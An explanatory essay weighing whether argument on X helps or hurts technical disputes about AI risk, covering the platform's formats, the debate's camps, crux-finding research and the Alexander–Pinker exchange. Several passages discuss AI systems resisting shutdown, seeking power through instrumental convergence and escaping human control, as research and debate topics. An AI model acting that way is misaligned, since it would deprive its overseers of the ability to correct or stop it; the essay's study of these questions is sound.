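# Whether social media debate improves or degrades technical disagreement about AI risk

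## Where AI risk is argued in public and what the sides disagree about

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Researchers have disagreed about how likely that is since long before today's chatbots. Safety researchers work on preventing such a catastrophe. Skeptics doubt that it is likely. Accelerationists want companies to build AI faster and tend to regard talk of catastrophe as an obstacle. These labels are loose, and many people fit two of them.

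People who disagree about AI risk argue in public mostly on X, formerly Twitter. Some think open argument there exposes errors and shows where the sides actually disagree, while others think mockery and loyalty to a camp harden positions that people might otherwise have revised. Both views mainly concern technical disagreement, meaning disputes about how AI systems work or will behave, or how fast they will improve. Disputes about values or policy are different, because two people can agree on every fact about a model and still want different laws. Evidence can in principle settle a technical dispute, so it makes sense to ask whether a given venue helps or hinders that.

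### Why X

According to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (September 2026), AI researchers were influential on Twitter long before Musk bought it. His purchase closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the people who then raced to build AI already knew one another from the platform. They still announce models, papers and job moves there, and argue about them before the press catches up. Researchers at Chinese labs use X to reach readers abroad. Executives have followed, including Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and opened an account in July 2026. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety that September in a series of posts that drew more than 100 million views.

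X hosts only part of the public debate about AI. Axios notes that people who care about AI are a tiny part of X's users, and Meta's rival network Threads had more daily mobile users in January 2026 (141.5 million against 125 million). Mathematicians also discuss AI on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. In *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon*, Uchiba and Miyazaki (2026) studied 24,920 posts by 272 accounts there and found that posts about AI for mathematics grew from 1.1% of the total in January 2026 to 11.5% in September. X is also not a neutral host, because it belongs to xAI, Musk's AI company, which competes with the labs whose staff argue on X.

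### Whom a post addresses

The formats on X look alike on the screen but reach different people. According to X's *About different types of posts*, an ordinary post goes to the author's followers. It is normally limited to 280 characters, though paying subscribers can write up to 25,000. For a longer argument, an author can write a thread, which X defines as "a series of connected posts from one person". A thread has the same audience as a post.

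The difference matters in replies and quote-posts. Suppose a safety researcher posts that a model resisted shutdown in a test, and a skeptic thinks the test was badly designed. If the skeptic replies, the researcher gets a notification. X also shows the reply to people who follow both of them, and to anyone else for whom its system rates the reply as relevant. The core audience is therefore people who follow both, which likely includes people from both camps.

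The skeptic can instead write a quote-post, which shows the researcher's post with the skeptic's comment on top. It goes to all of the skeptic's followers, and X recommends it to users who want their whole following to see an answer. The conversation then moves to the quote-post. According to X's *How to Repost*, people who reply there do not automatically bring the original author into the discussion; someone has to mention the author by name. The researcher cannot prevent quote-posts by closing replies, since X does not extend such restrictions to them. People can use quote-posts for careful rebuttals or for dunks, which are public ridicule meant for one's own side.

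X users can choose a "Following" tab, which holds only posts from accounts they follow, or a "For you" tab, which adds posts from strangers, chosen partly by popularity. X published the code behind the "For you" tab in January 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land reported that a neural network built on xAI's Grok model had replaced the older hand-written rules. According to X's notes on the code, the system pools posts from followed accounts with posts from the rest of the platform, predicts how likely the reader is to engage with each, and orders them by a weighted combination of those predictions. Experiments have tested how this kind of engagement ranking affects readers. It also means that someone who writes for a few thousand colleagues cannot know who else will read the post.

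### The camps

An exploratory mapping of AI accounts on the platform gives a rough idea of who is arguing. Its authors began with about 50 accounts picked by hand and worked outward through the records of who follows whom, using a language model to score how much each account had to say about AI. They left out organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. For the top 740 or so accounts they collected about 400,000 posts, all written after 1 March 2023. A language model summarized each account's views and sorted the summaries into five clusters:

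- a pragmatic safety establishment, which expects human-level AI within five to ten years, sees catastrophic risks, and thinks that good institutions and engineering can handle them;
- people with a high "p(doom)", the slang for one's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, who think superintelligence kills everyone by default and want an international moratorium;
- frontier capability maximizers, who think that more computing power and data will lead to human-level AI, and that safety is an engineering problem to solve along the way;
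- open-source democratizers, who fear a few closed labs more than they fear the technology, and want developers to publish their models;
- paradigm skeptics, who think today's language models lack basic components of intelligence and would rather discuss the harm that AI does now.

The paper describes its work as exploratory, and the results should be given no more weight than that. A different starting list or model might have produced different clusters. The study also excludes people with more than 300,000 followers, whose arguments the most readers see. Still, the clusters are useful because they suggest that the debate has more than two sides. People in the first two clusters worry about catastrophe, but one group wants to build advanced AI carefully and the other wants nobody to build it. The third and fourth clusters both contain people an outsider might call accelerationists, but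 they disagree about who should hold the models.

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Justen gives a fuller history in *A guide to the AI tribes*. He discloses that the journalism center where he works takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. He writes that effective accelerationism, or e/acc, grew out of X's culture in late 2022, helped by a then-anonymous account. He also describes how researchers and activists concerned with bias and present harms have merged into a broader coalition, which he associates with Bluesky, a rival network. Some of the sharpest critics of both safety researchers and accelerationists may therefore be arguing somewhere other than X. Justen also reports "persistent online attacks" between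 two wings of the safety camp, with the AI company Anthropic as a flashpoint. He warns that views within a camp vary a good deal, so knowing someone's group is not enough to know what they believe.

### What a crux is

If a person's camp does not reveal what they believe, one has to look at their reasons. A useful term here is *crux*, a claim that a disagreement depends on. Bensinger, Arnold and gjm, writing on a forum for AI safety research, define a crux for a belief B as another belief C such that changing one's mind about C would also change one's mind a lot about B. For example, someone's crux for believing it is raining might be that they can see and feel water falling on them.

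Most beliefs have several cruxes, claims that would change a person's mind if shown to be wrong, and some matter more than others. Much of what people say in an argument is not a crux, and even a long, heated argument full of true statements may not include one. For example, a skeptic may mock a bad prediction that a safety researcher made in 2015, and the researcher may concede the point, without either changing their view of the next ten years.

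### Where the experts part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to identify the cruxes of disagreement about AI risk. Instead of posts on X, it uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, from the first episode in April 2018 to number 493 in March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours, so guests have time to explain themselves. This makes the study a good baseline for comparison with arguments that have to fit into a post.

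The method treats an opinion as the end of a chain of premises. Each premise is one of five types: factual (how things are or have been), forecast (how they will be), causal (one thing brings about or prevents another), definitional (what a term covers), or evaluative (whether something is good or bad). Premises are linked in three ways. Some work in combination, some imply others, and some evaluate what another premise describes.

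Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarize what each guest said about AI's risks, then extract the conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed. At each step, two models worked independently and a third compared their results and produced the final version. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of premises and conclusions and accepted 196 without reservation.

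On existential risk, the models identified 209 conclusions: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person, which left 9,182 pairs. They judged that one speaker could not hold both conclusions at once in 7,526 of these pairs (82.0%). By the same test, only 36.9% of opposed pairs about jobs and 25.7% of those about AI and human relationships were in conflict. So the dispute about existential risk is mostly real disagreement rather than people talking about different things.

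The next step was to find the premises that clash. If settling one clash would make another disappear, the first is a root and the second derives from it. The table compares the share of roots that involve each kind of premise with the share expected if people clashed over each kind in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root clashes | Expected share | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
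|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are over causal claims and forecasts. Guests constantly cite current facts but seldom disagree about them, and they disagree about values even less often.

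Koçak and colleagues raise an objection to that last result themselves. People often leave their values unspoken, so a study of what they say might miss a moral conflict. The researchers reply that their method recovers unstated premises, and that an earlier adversarial collaboration on AI risk pointed the same way. (In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle on methods and investigate together why they differ.) The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, since the models can only infer unstated values. The researchers also concede that their scheme has no separate place for disputes about what counts as a reason to believe something, and this gap is harder to close. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the podcast's optimists, raises such a dispute when he argues that claims about AI extinction are unfalsifiable and so not science.

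### LeCun and Yampolskiy

One guest, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that gradual development will keep them manageable. Another, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, concluded that permanently controlling superintelligence is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine.

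LeCun compared AI to the jet engine, which engineers made both better and safer by refining it over decades, without starting from a general theory of safe turbojets. He argued that AI will also arrive gradually, with systems as smart as a cat first, and that engineers will add guardrails as they go. If some systems go rogue, he said, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy argued that permanent safety would require the most complex program ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while modifying itself. He said no one has kept even an ordinary complex program free of bugs indefinitely, and a bug that caused an existential catastrophe could not be fixed afterward.

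Koçak and colleagues find seven disagreements between these chains and trace them to three root disagreements. The first is a forecast about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether many good AI systems can contain a bad one, so that failures remain recoverable. The third, which they label factual, is whether the old pattern of threat and countermeasure applies to a disaster nobody survives. The other four all derive from the first. One of those four, the dispute over jet engines and perpetual motion, would make the liveliest quote-posts.

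The example also shows limits of the method. Read literally, the two conclusions are compatible, since one could think the risk manageable and still deny that anyone can guarantee safety forever. The researchers tuned this stage to miss as few disagreements as possible, so the 82% may be somewhat high. A root clash also need not be a crux for both people. LeCun's case for gradual guardrails would fail if he came to expect a sudden jump in ability, but Yampolskiy could keep his conclusion even if he came to expect slow progress, because a slow start would not make a century without bugs easier to achieve. The two men might have found this out by questioning each other, but the study compares separate interviews.

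The overall finding still gives reason to hope that argument can help. Researchers can check forecasts against evidence as time passes and can test causal claims, while differences in values call for negotiation. But Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes now rooted in forecasts and causal models could harden into conflicts of identity.

### A crux inside a concept

When the researchers grouped the causal stories on each side, the most common pessimistic one was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. One of the optimists' answers was that people design AI, whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. Both stories bear on *instrumental convergence*, a recurring idea in the public debate that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. *Will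 artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) illustrates it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot that wants only to bring coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. So the reply that AI lacks animal drives does not, on its own, answer the argument.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the leading arguments for AI catastrophe do not establish the claim they need. He separates three claims that are often all called "instrumental convergence". The weakest is that certain means, such as power, would help an agent reach a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those means. The strongest, which an argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue them far enough to permanently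 disempower humanity. Thorstad grants that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He adds that language models already show moral understanding. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give people tumors to speed up a cure for cancer. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent would act, which is what Thorstad says his opponents must prove.

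Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favored in advance, and asks whether most such goals would make power worth having. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim. But one cannot always say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases the claim yields no prediction. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-total power.

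In a careless exchange, one person defends the weak claim with the coffee robot, another attacks the strong claim with the bank robbery, and both think they have won. They can easily miss the crux of their disagreement, which is whether an artificial agent would have anything like the scruples that keep most people from robbing banks.

### Four tests

An exchange on X can be useful or worthless whether it is rude or polite, so tone alone is a poor guide to its value, and four other tests work better.

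The first test is whether a reader of the exchange could name a crux, meaning a claim that would change one side's conclusion if it turned out false, such as LeCun's forecast of gradual progress. The second is whether errors get corrected. Format affects this because people who saw an error in a quote-post may never see a correction made in a reply.

The third test is whether anyone updates, meaning they change how confident they are in a claim because of new evidence or argument. A small shift in confidence counts as much as a complete change of mind. This is the hardest of the four tests to observe because people can change their minds without announcing it, so a lack of public retractions proves little.

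The last test is whether onlookers, who vastly outnumber the people arguing, come away understanding the dispute better or only more certain of whom they dislike. Koçak and colleagues place most of their hope in onlookers, since a reader can learn exactly where LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree even if neither man changes his mind.

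## The case that public argument improves the disagreement

On September 20, 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used X to challenge the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast with one ending in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone, and Pinker thinks most such scenarios are preposterous. Alexander told him that the next step was to "defend your position in public against someone who will push back against it". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but he agreed that people should defend their ideas against criticism.

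Defenders of arguing about AI risk on X hold that AI experts work in groups that rarely meet, and that people find flaws in an opponent's reasoning more easily than in their own. They add that readers benefit from a record of who claimed what, and that the argument will happen on X whether or not careful people join in. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest. In its strongest form, the case does not require anyone to be polite or to change their mind on the spot.

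### Researchers who otherwise never meet

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety researchers came to have their own funders, training programs and forums. Academics long dismissed the field as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, and peer review was too slow for people who expected human-level AI within a few years. Many safety researchers now publish first on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment for a living have to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum. Transformer has ties to the field it is criticizing, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest.

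Krueger has written that safety researchers outside universities tend to give three reasons for not publishing in mainstream machine learning venues: they do not know how to write such papers, they are too busy, and they already work with everyone they want to talk to. The last reason is the worrying one, because people who talk only to colleagues can miss what others already know. For example, natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods.

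X gives these groups somewhere to read each other. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a machine learning conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. So a specialist who recognizes an old method in a new paper can point it out at once, without belonging to the author's forum. But X may also weaken the conferences it supplements, because researchers have less reason to submit to them if their standing depends on likes.

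How little do the groups know of each other's work? Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI. Their answers fell into two clusters:

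- People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated.
- People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to agree that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The first group knew less about safety research. The most worried respondents, for their part, knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

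In the survey's detailed results, 21% of these experts knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field's abstract instead reports that only 21% had heard of the concept, which is the survey's best-known figure but understates their familiarity. In addition, 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what the term refers to, so some of them evidently had the idea without being familiar with the term.

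Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, a platform that shows skeptics the research should do a lot of good. The survey results offer some support: 15% of respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the overall relationships are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about safety, so the influence may run the other way. And about ten respondents (9.3%) were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship that Field also held.

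Field also tested the idea more directly by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Afterward, respondents were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the article did. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result counts against the hope that skeptics only need to see the arguments.

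X does not bring everyone together either. Reece (2025), a blogger, watched the technology writer Anil Dash attempt a nuanced conversation about AI among skeptics on Bluesky. Reece wrote that the AI researchers were all still on X and would not move somewhere they would only face criticism, and concluded, "So we're back to information bubbles." This is one person's impression, but it fits Justen's account of where critics of AI's present harms have gathered. The argument from insularity is strongest for academics, safety researchers and company staff, who all still use X, and weakest for critics who have left.

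### Why an opponent might help

Field's respondents could read a warning but could not question its author. Defenders of public argument can reply that this back-and-forth between reader and author is what makes people think better. The main theory behind that reply comes from the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber.

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory holds that reasoning evolved for communication. *Should Mercier and Sperber change the way we teach and study reasoning?* quotes their 2011 claim that exchanging arguments makes communication "more reliable and hence more advantageous". A speaker uses reasoning to find support for a claim, and a listener uses it to decide whether to accept the claim. Psychologists have often treated reasoning as a tool for reaching the truth alone, but people are strangely bad at that because they look mostly for reasons to believe what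 they already believe. On Mercier and Sperber's view, this one-sidedness does most harm when someone thinks alone. In a good argument it divides the work, because each side builds its own case and looks for holes in the other's.

The most striking evidence comes from a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, showing for instance A, K, 4 and 7, and know that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the 4 doesn't need checking.

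*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reviews experiments that compare people reasoning alone with people reasoning in groups. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 10% to 20% of participants solved a logic puzzle alone, while 70% to 80% solved it when they could discuss it in small groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains. In one, the success rate rose from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups, and in another it rose from 20% to 63%. Psychologists call the usual pattern "truth wins", meaning that once one member understands the problem, the group adopts that person's answer. *Reasoning as a social competence* notes that groups sometimes do better than any of their members.

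To test whether these results arise simply because groups follow their most confident member, Trouche and colleagues removed the discussion. They gave 42 people recruited at a Paris university three short problems, including this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. After answering, each participant read a printed argument from an earlier participant that gave no sign of how sure that person was. People with a wrong answer who saw an argument for the right one switched in 45% of cases, and nobody with a right answer switched to a wrong one.

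In both this study and Field's survey, people read a short text and could not talk to its author. The Paris participants often changed their minds, while Field's experts hardly did. The studies differ in many ways, but an obvious one is that anyone can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers, and there is no five-minute check for whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown. So conversation may matter less than having an answer that one person can demonstrate to another.

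When people cannot check an answer, they rely more on confidence. Trouche and colleagues report that, for questions of judgment, one can often predict a group's conclusion by averaging its members' opinions and giving the confident ones more weight. Confidence can mislead people even in mathematics. In an earlier experiment with easy problems, the more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Another team found that when only one person had the right answer, that person sometimes kept quiet because they were unsure of it, and an unsure person has even less reason to post on X.

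The laboratory groups also had the advantages of being small and having time to work on the same problem. People on X can leave at any point, and thousands of others may be watching. Moshman cautions that groups can be less rational than their members, and that good argument depends on a group's size and circumstances and on respect for reasons and people. AI risk is also a harder subject than the laboratory problems, since Koçak and colleagues traced most disagreement about existential risk to forecasts and causal claims.

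Public argument should therefore work best on the parts of a dispute that readers can check, such as a misquoted paper or a faulty calculation. Arguments over a published mathematical model, like the dispute on X about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also include points that readers can check. Mercier and Sperber's theory gives much less reason to expect a thread to settle whether AI's abilities will grow gradually.

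Hostility between the camps may not be the main obstacle. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports experiments in which participants with conflicting interests worked on the selection task in competitive auctions and learned as much as cooperating groups did. The researchers attribute this to the pooling of information and to participants seeing their payoffs. X pools a lot of information, but it rewards people with attention, which a wrong post can earn as easily as a right one. Bets on future events would be closer to the auctions. Alexander had wanted a bet on the outcome of his debate, to be decided by an audience vote, and Pinker asked whether bets should be about verifiable predictions instead.

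### What onlookers can learn

Public argument might benefit readers even if no one on either side changes their mind, because it leaves a record that lets anyone compare what a person predicted with what happened.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) listed three occasions, in 2019, 2022 and 2023, on which he thought Pinker had doubted that AI would get much more capable. In 2022 they discussed a failure that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had found in GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. It could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023 Pinker noted that the models of the day could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was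 also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander pointed out that by October 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

Arguing in public lets readers check these forecasts without having to trust either man, but X is not the only place to do so. The 2022 exchange took place on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, and Pinker made the 2023 remark to Harvard's official newspaper. Pinker's opponent chose the examples, and a missed forecast need not be a crux of the disagreement. Pinker argues more broadly that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. He could admit that he underestimated language models and still think that no AI will exterminate humanity.

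Pinker's deeper objection is that audiences reward the wrong things. He calls formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He argues that they reduce a complex issue to two sides and favor clever put-downs, and that the vote depends on who turned up. He was writing about debates on a stage, but the same complaints apply to an exchange of quote-posts. Alexander admitted that he had wanted an in-person debate partly to watch Pinker squirm, and he conceded that such debates are bad for finding the truth.

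Alexander and Pinker wrote essays instead. Pinker (2026) replied again that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a 52-minute read by his publisher's estimate, and remained unconvinced by the predictions of doom. Four days later, Robbins (2026) assessed the dispute in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, written in Rand's voice. Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban. On this reading, they disagree only about the nature of AI, starting with what it means to call it "smarter" than a person.

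This is some evidence for the argument from onlookers. Neither man had persuaded the other, yet a reader could say what they agreed on and roughly where they disagreed. But Robbins worked from the essays, not the posts, and is surely more attentive than most people who saw the original challenge. He also jokingly awards points to each man and takes half a point from Pinker for length, which shows how easily even a careful reader starts to treat a debate as a contest.

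### If careful people stay away

The last argument for joining in applies even if X is a poor place to argue. Its defenders say the debate will continue there anyway, so if careful people leave, only careless ones will be left.

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, X users posted long threads claiming to expose people who warn about AI as part of a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups promoted this story and that it influenced several politicians and the White House. Johnston writes for an advocacy newsletter that takes a side in the dispute, so the claims about who was behind the threads need independent confirmation. But if politicians get their views of AI risk even partly from X, safety researchers who stay off it miss a chance to influence them.

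*20 critiques of AI safety that I found on Twitter* supports engaging with hostile critics only if doing so reduces the risk from AI, but notes that some of them are influential and calls public opinion "a strategic asset". Gaining influence may be a good reason to post, but a campaign can win over the public without improving anyone's understanding of how AI will behave.

Some safety researchers think that good conversations about advanced AI spread slowly through machine learning because people who become worried seldom tell their colleagues. They hesitate because the subject sounds like science fiction and colleagues may hear it as an attack on their field. If everyone keeps quiet, each person can mistake the others' silence for disagreement. These researchers propose that people state their views bluntly and in public.

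Surveys suggest that concern is common. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a much larger 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. These figures are consistent with a silent majority, but they do not show that the worried respondents had kept quiet.

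The same researchers recall an episode that complicates the case for careful people. In 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote a sober warning about AI, but it did not get people talking. Elon Musk got them talking when he posted about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and then remarked offhand that AI developers were "summoning the demon". If the researchers are right, bluntness and fame drew attention that a careful warning had not, and careful researchers who join X cannot assume that anyone will listen.

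Some people in the safety camp suggest a compromise for those who fear that the platform will damage their thinking. Such people could keep an account only for AI, think and write elsewhere, post links to the finished work, and stay courteous when others are not. This would put careful work in front of strangers and leave a record that readers can check. But an author who only posts links never has to answer objections, and according to Mercier and Sperber's theory, having to answer opponents makes people reason better.

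## The case that it degrades the disagreement

People who want safety researchers to stay off X doubt that answering opponents there resembles the small-group discussions that support Mercier and Sperber's view. On X, a crowd watches, the feed promotes some versions of an argument over others, and many readers distrust the other side before it says anything. Critics of the platform think each of these conditions makes a technical dispute worse.

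### What posting does to the people who post

The harshest critics advise alignment researchers not to use X at all. They think it draws people into a fast cycle of posting and seeking approval, and that regular users, including those who mostly read, come to think the way people post. On this view, users' thoughts become short, vague and reactive, and users start to care about status and treat disagreements as fights between groups instead of mistakes to clear up. The critics think alignment researchers have the most to lose because their work demands unusually clear thinking.

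Some reply that most people who care about AI safety are not alignment researchers, and many already spend idle time on X, so they would lose little by arguing there. Supporters of abstaining answer that they object mainly to the habits of thought that arguing on X encourages, which anyone can pick up, rather than to the lost time. They doubt that influence there is worth acquiring those habits.

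Other replies question whether the harm is real. Some people expect to be fine as long as X is not the center of their social life. They add that someone who stays reasonable while opponents turn nasty will win readers over. Even some who avoid X accept that people working on policy may need to use it. This fits Axios' account of technical arguments spreading across the platform in real time.

In a LessWrong discussion about why some writers post only on X, one participant adapts the forum's saying that politics is the mind-killer and calls Twitter "the mind mass-murderer". This reader feels they have learned something from the long essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime safety researcher who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, but his Twitter posts leave them frustrated and angry. Because Yudkowsky wrote both, the comparison suggests that the venue matters as well as the people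 in it. But the essays also cover different subjects from the posts, and a reader's anger is a poor measure of whether a post is right.

None of these people measured anything. Those who quit X are not typical users, and gradual changes in one's own thinking are hard to notice. This is equally true for people who are sure the platform would not affect them.

The lost time is easier to see. *Why social media algorithms are actively hurting EA*, written by someone who used to work on product growth for technology companies, describes very capable researchers spending hours in long threads to correct bad-faith readings of their work. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI risk as a major cause.) The piece also raises the question of whether specialist communicators should take over. That would save researchers time, but the person hearing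 an objection would no longer be the one who could change the research in response.

### Which version of an idea spreads

The same author thinks the feed changes the ideas themselves. In product growth, the rule was to remove "cognitive friction" so that users would feel something instantly and share it easily. But careful reasoning about large risks requires friction, because readers have to slow down to take in complicated information. A complicated idea goes viral only after someone reduces it to a provocative line. In the author's words, "The algorithm rewards the most extreme version of the idea." The author recalls that during public arguments about AI timelines, researchers often could not recognize their own ideas in the versions that trended.

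By the time a researcher's modest claim about instrumental convergence reaches a skeptic's feed, for example, it might have become the claim that every AI will try to kill us. The skeptic rebuts that, the researcher protests that nobody said it, and they never discuss what they actually disagree about.

The author is confident about these incentives but offers no data. The argument also depends on people engaging more with extreme versions, because X's notes on its code describe a system that predicts engagement. Experiments on feeds are a better guide to whether people do this than anyone's impressions. The author does not favor abstaining and calls deleting every account unrealistic.

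Simplification can also affect how people see the camps. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) examines the supposed conflict between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety". It begins with a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers concerned about AI's effects on society objected that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing.

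Bristow and colleagues argue that the caricature that followed misrepresents both ethics people and safety people. In it, ethics people care about present harms such as bias, see social causes behind them and dismiss recent progress as hype, while safety people care about extinction, see it as a technical problem and believe the hype. In practice, both groups think companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both support many of the same policies. Many people hold a mix of views that fits neither stereotype.

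Safety and ethics researchers differ in their values, among other things, but one of their deepest disagreements is about a forecast. Safety researchers generally think that if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues trace several other quarrels to that disagreement, including how urgent the problem is, who should get funding, and whether people who warn of rogue AI are sincere. Someone who sees only two hostile teams can easily miss the disagreement about the forecast and assume the dispute is about character.

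Bristow and colleagues worry that the caricature could become true. If people who join a team also adopt all its opinions, few "surprising validators" remain. These people admit that the other side has a point or criticize their own, which makes each group easier for the other to understand. Some safety researchers have proposed a similar rule for X, that people should correct a bad argument against an opponent whenever they would correct the same argument against a friend.

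But Bristow and colleagues blame traditional media as well as social media for overstating the conflict, and they do not measure how much either contributed. Their paper gives good reasons to think the binary is false, but much weaker reasons to think X created it. News outlets still disagree about how to describe the debate. In September 2026, eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) reported that the debate "has hardened into warring camps", with a cautious middle. Eleven days later, McQue described many competing voices. The supposed enemies in 2023 were both worried about AI, whereas those in 2026 were people who feared it and people who promoted it.

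### Speaking at an audience

Eugen Rochko, who created Mastodon, explained in 2018 why his network would not have quote-posts. His statement is reproduced in *Design Example*, part of an online textbook on social media ethics. He thought the feature tempts people to quote when they should reply, so that "you speak at your audience instead of with the person you are talking to". He added that even quoting an awful comment to ridicule it shows it to more people.

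His argument applies to the search for cruxes. To find one, a person usually has to ask an opponent what would change their mind and wait for an answer. A skeptic who quote-posts a researcher's shutdown test with a joke doesn't need an answer, because the skeptic's followers can enjoy the joke whether or not the researcher has a good explanation.

The textbook also gives the other side, calling the evidence unclear on whether quote-posts increase harassment, which people can also carry out through replies and private messages. Jonathan Flowers argued that quote-posts and hashtags supported the call and response central to Black Twitter. The writer Leslie Ye valued Twitter because it let people without institutional power hold the powerful to account. In a dispute about AI, a user could likewise put an executive's new safety promise next to an old one that the company broke.

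Rochko said in January 2023 that he no longer felt as strongly, and four months later he announced that quote-posts were coming. Mastodon (2025) said that many groups use them to build consensus and that the lack of them had kept people from joining. The version described in Mastodon's *Introducing quote posts* (2025) lets authors decide whether others may quote them, notifies them when someone does, and lets them remove their post from the quote.

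These controls protect the person quoted, but they do little about the temptation Rochko described, because someone with permission to quote can still perform for followers. They also hinder technical argument, since an author who has posted a faulty calculation can remove it from the post that points out the fault.

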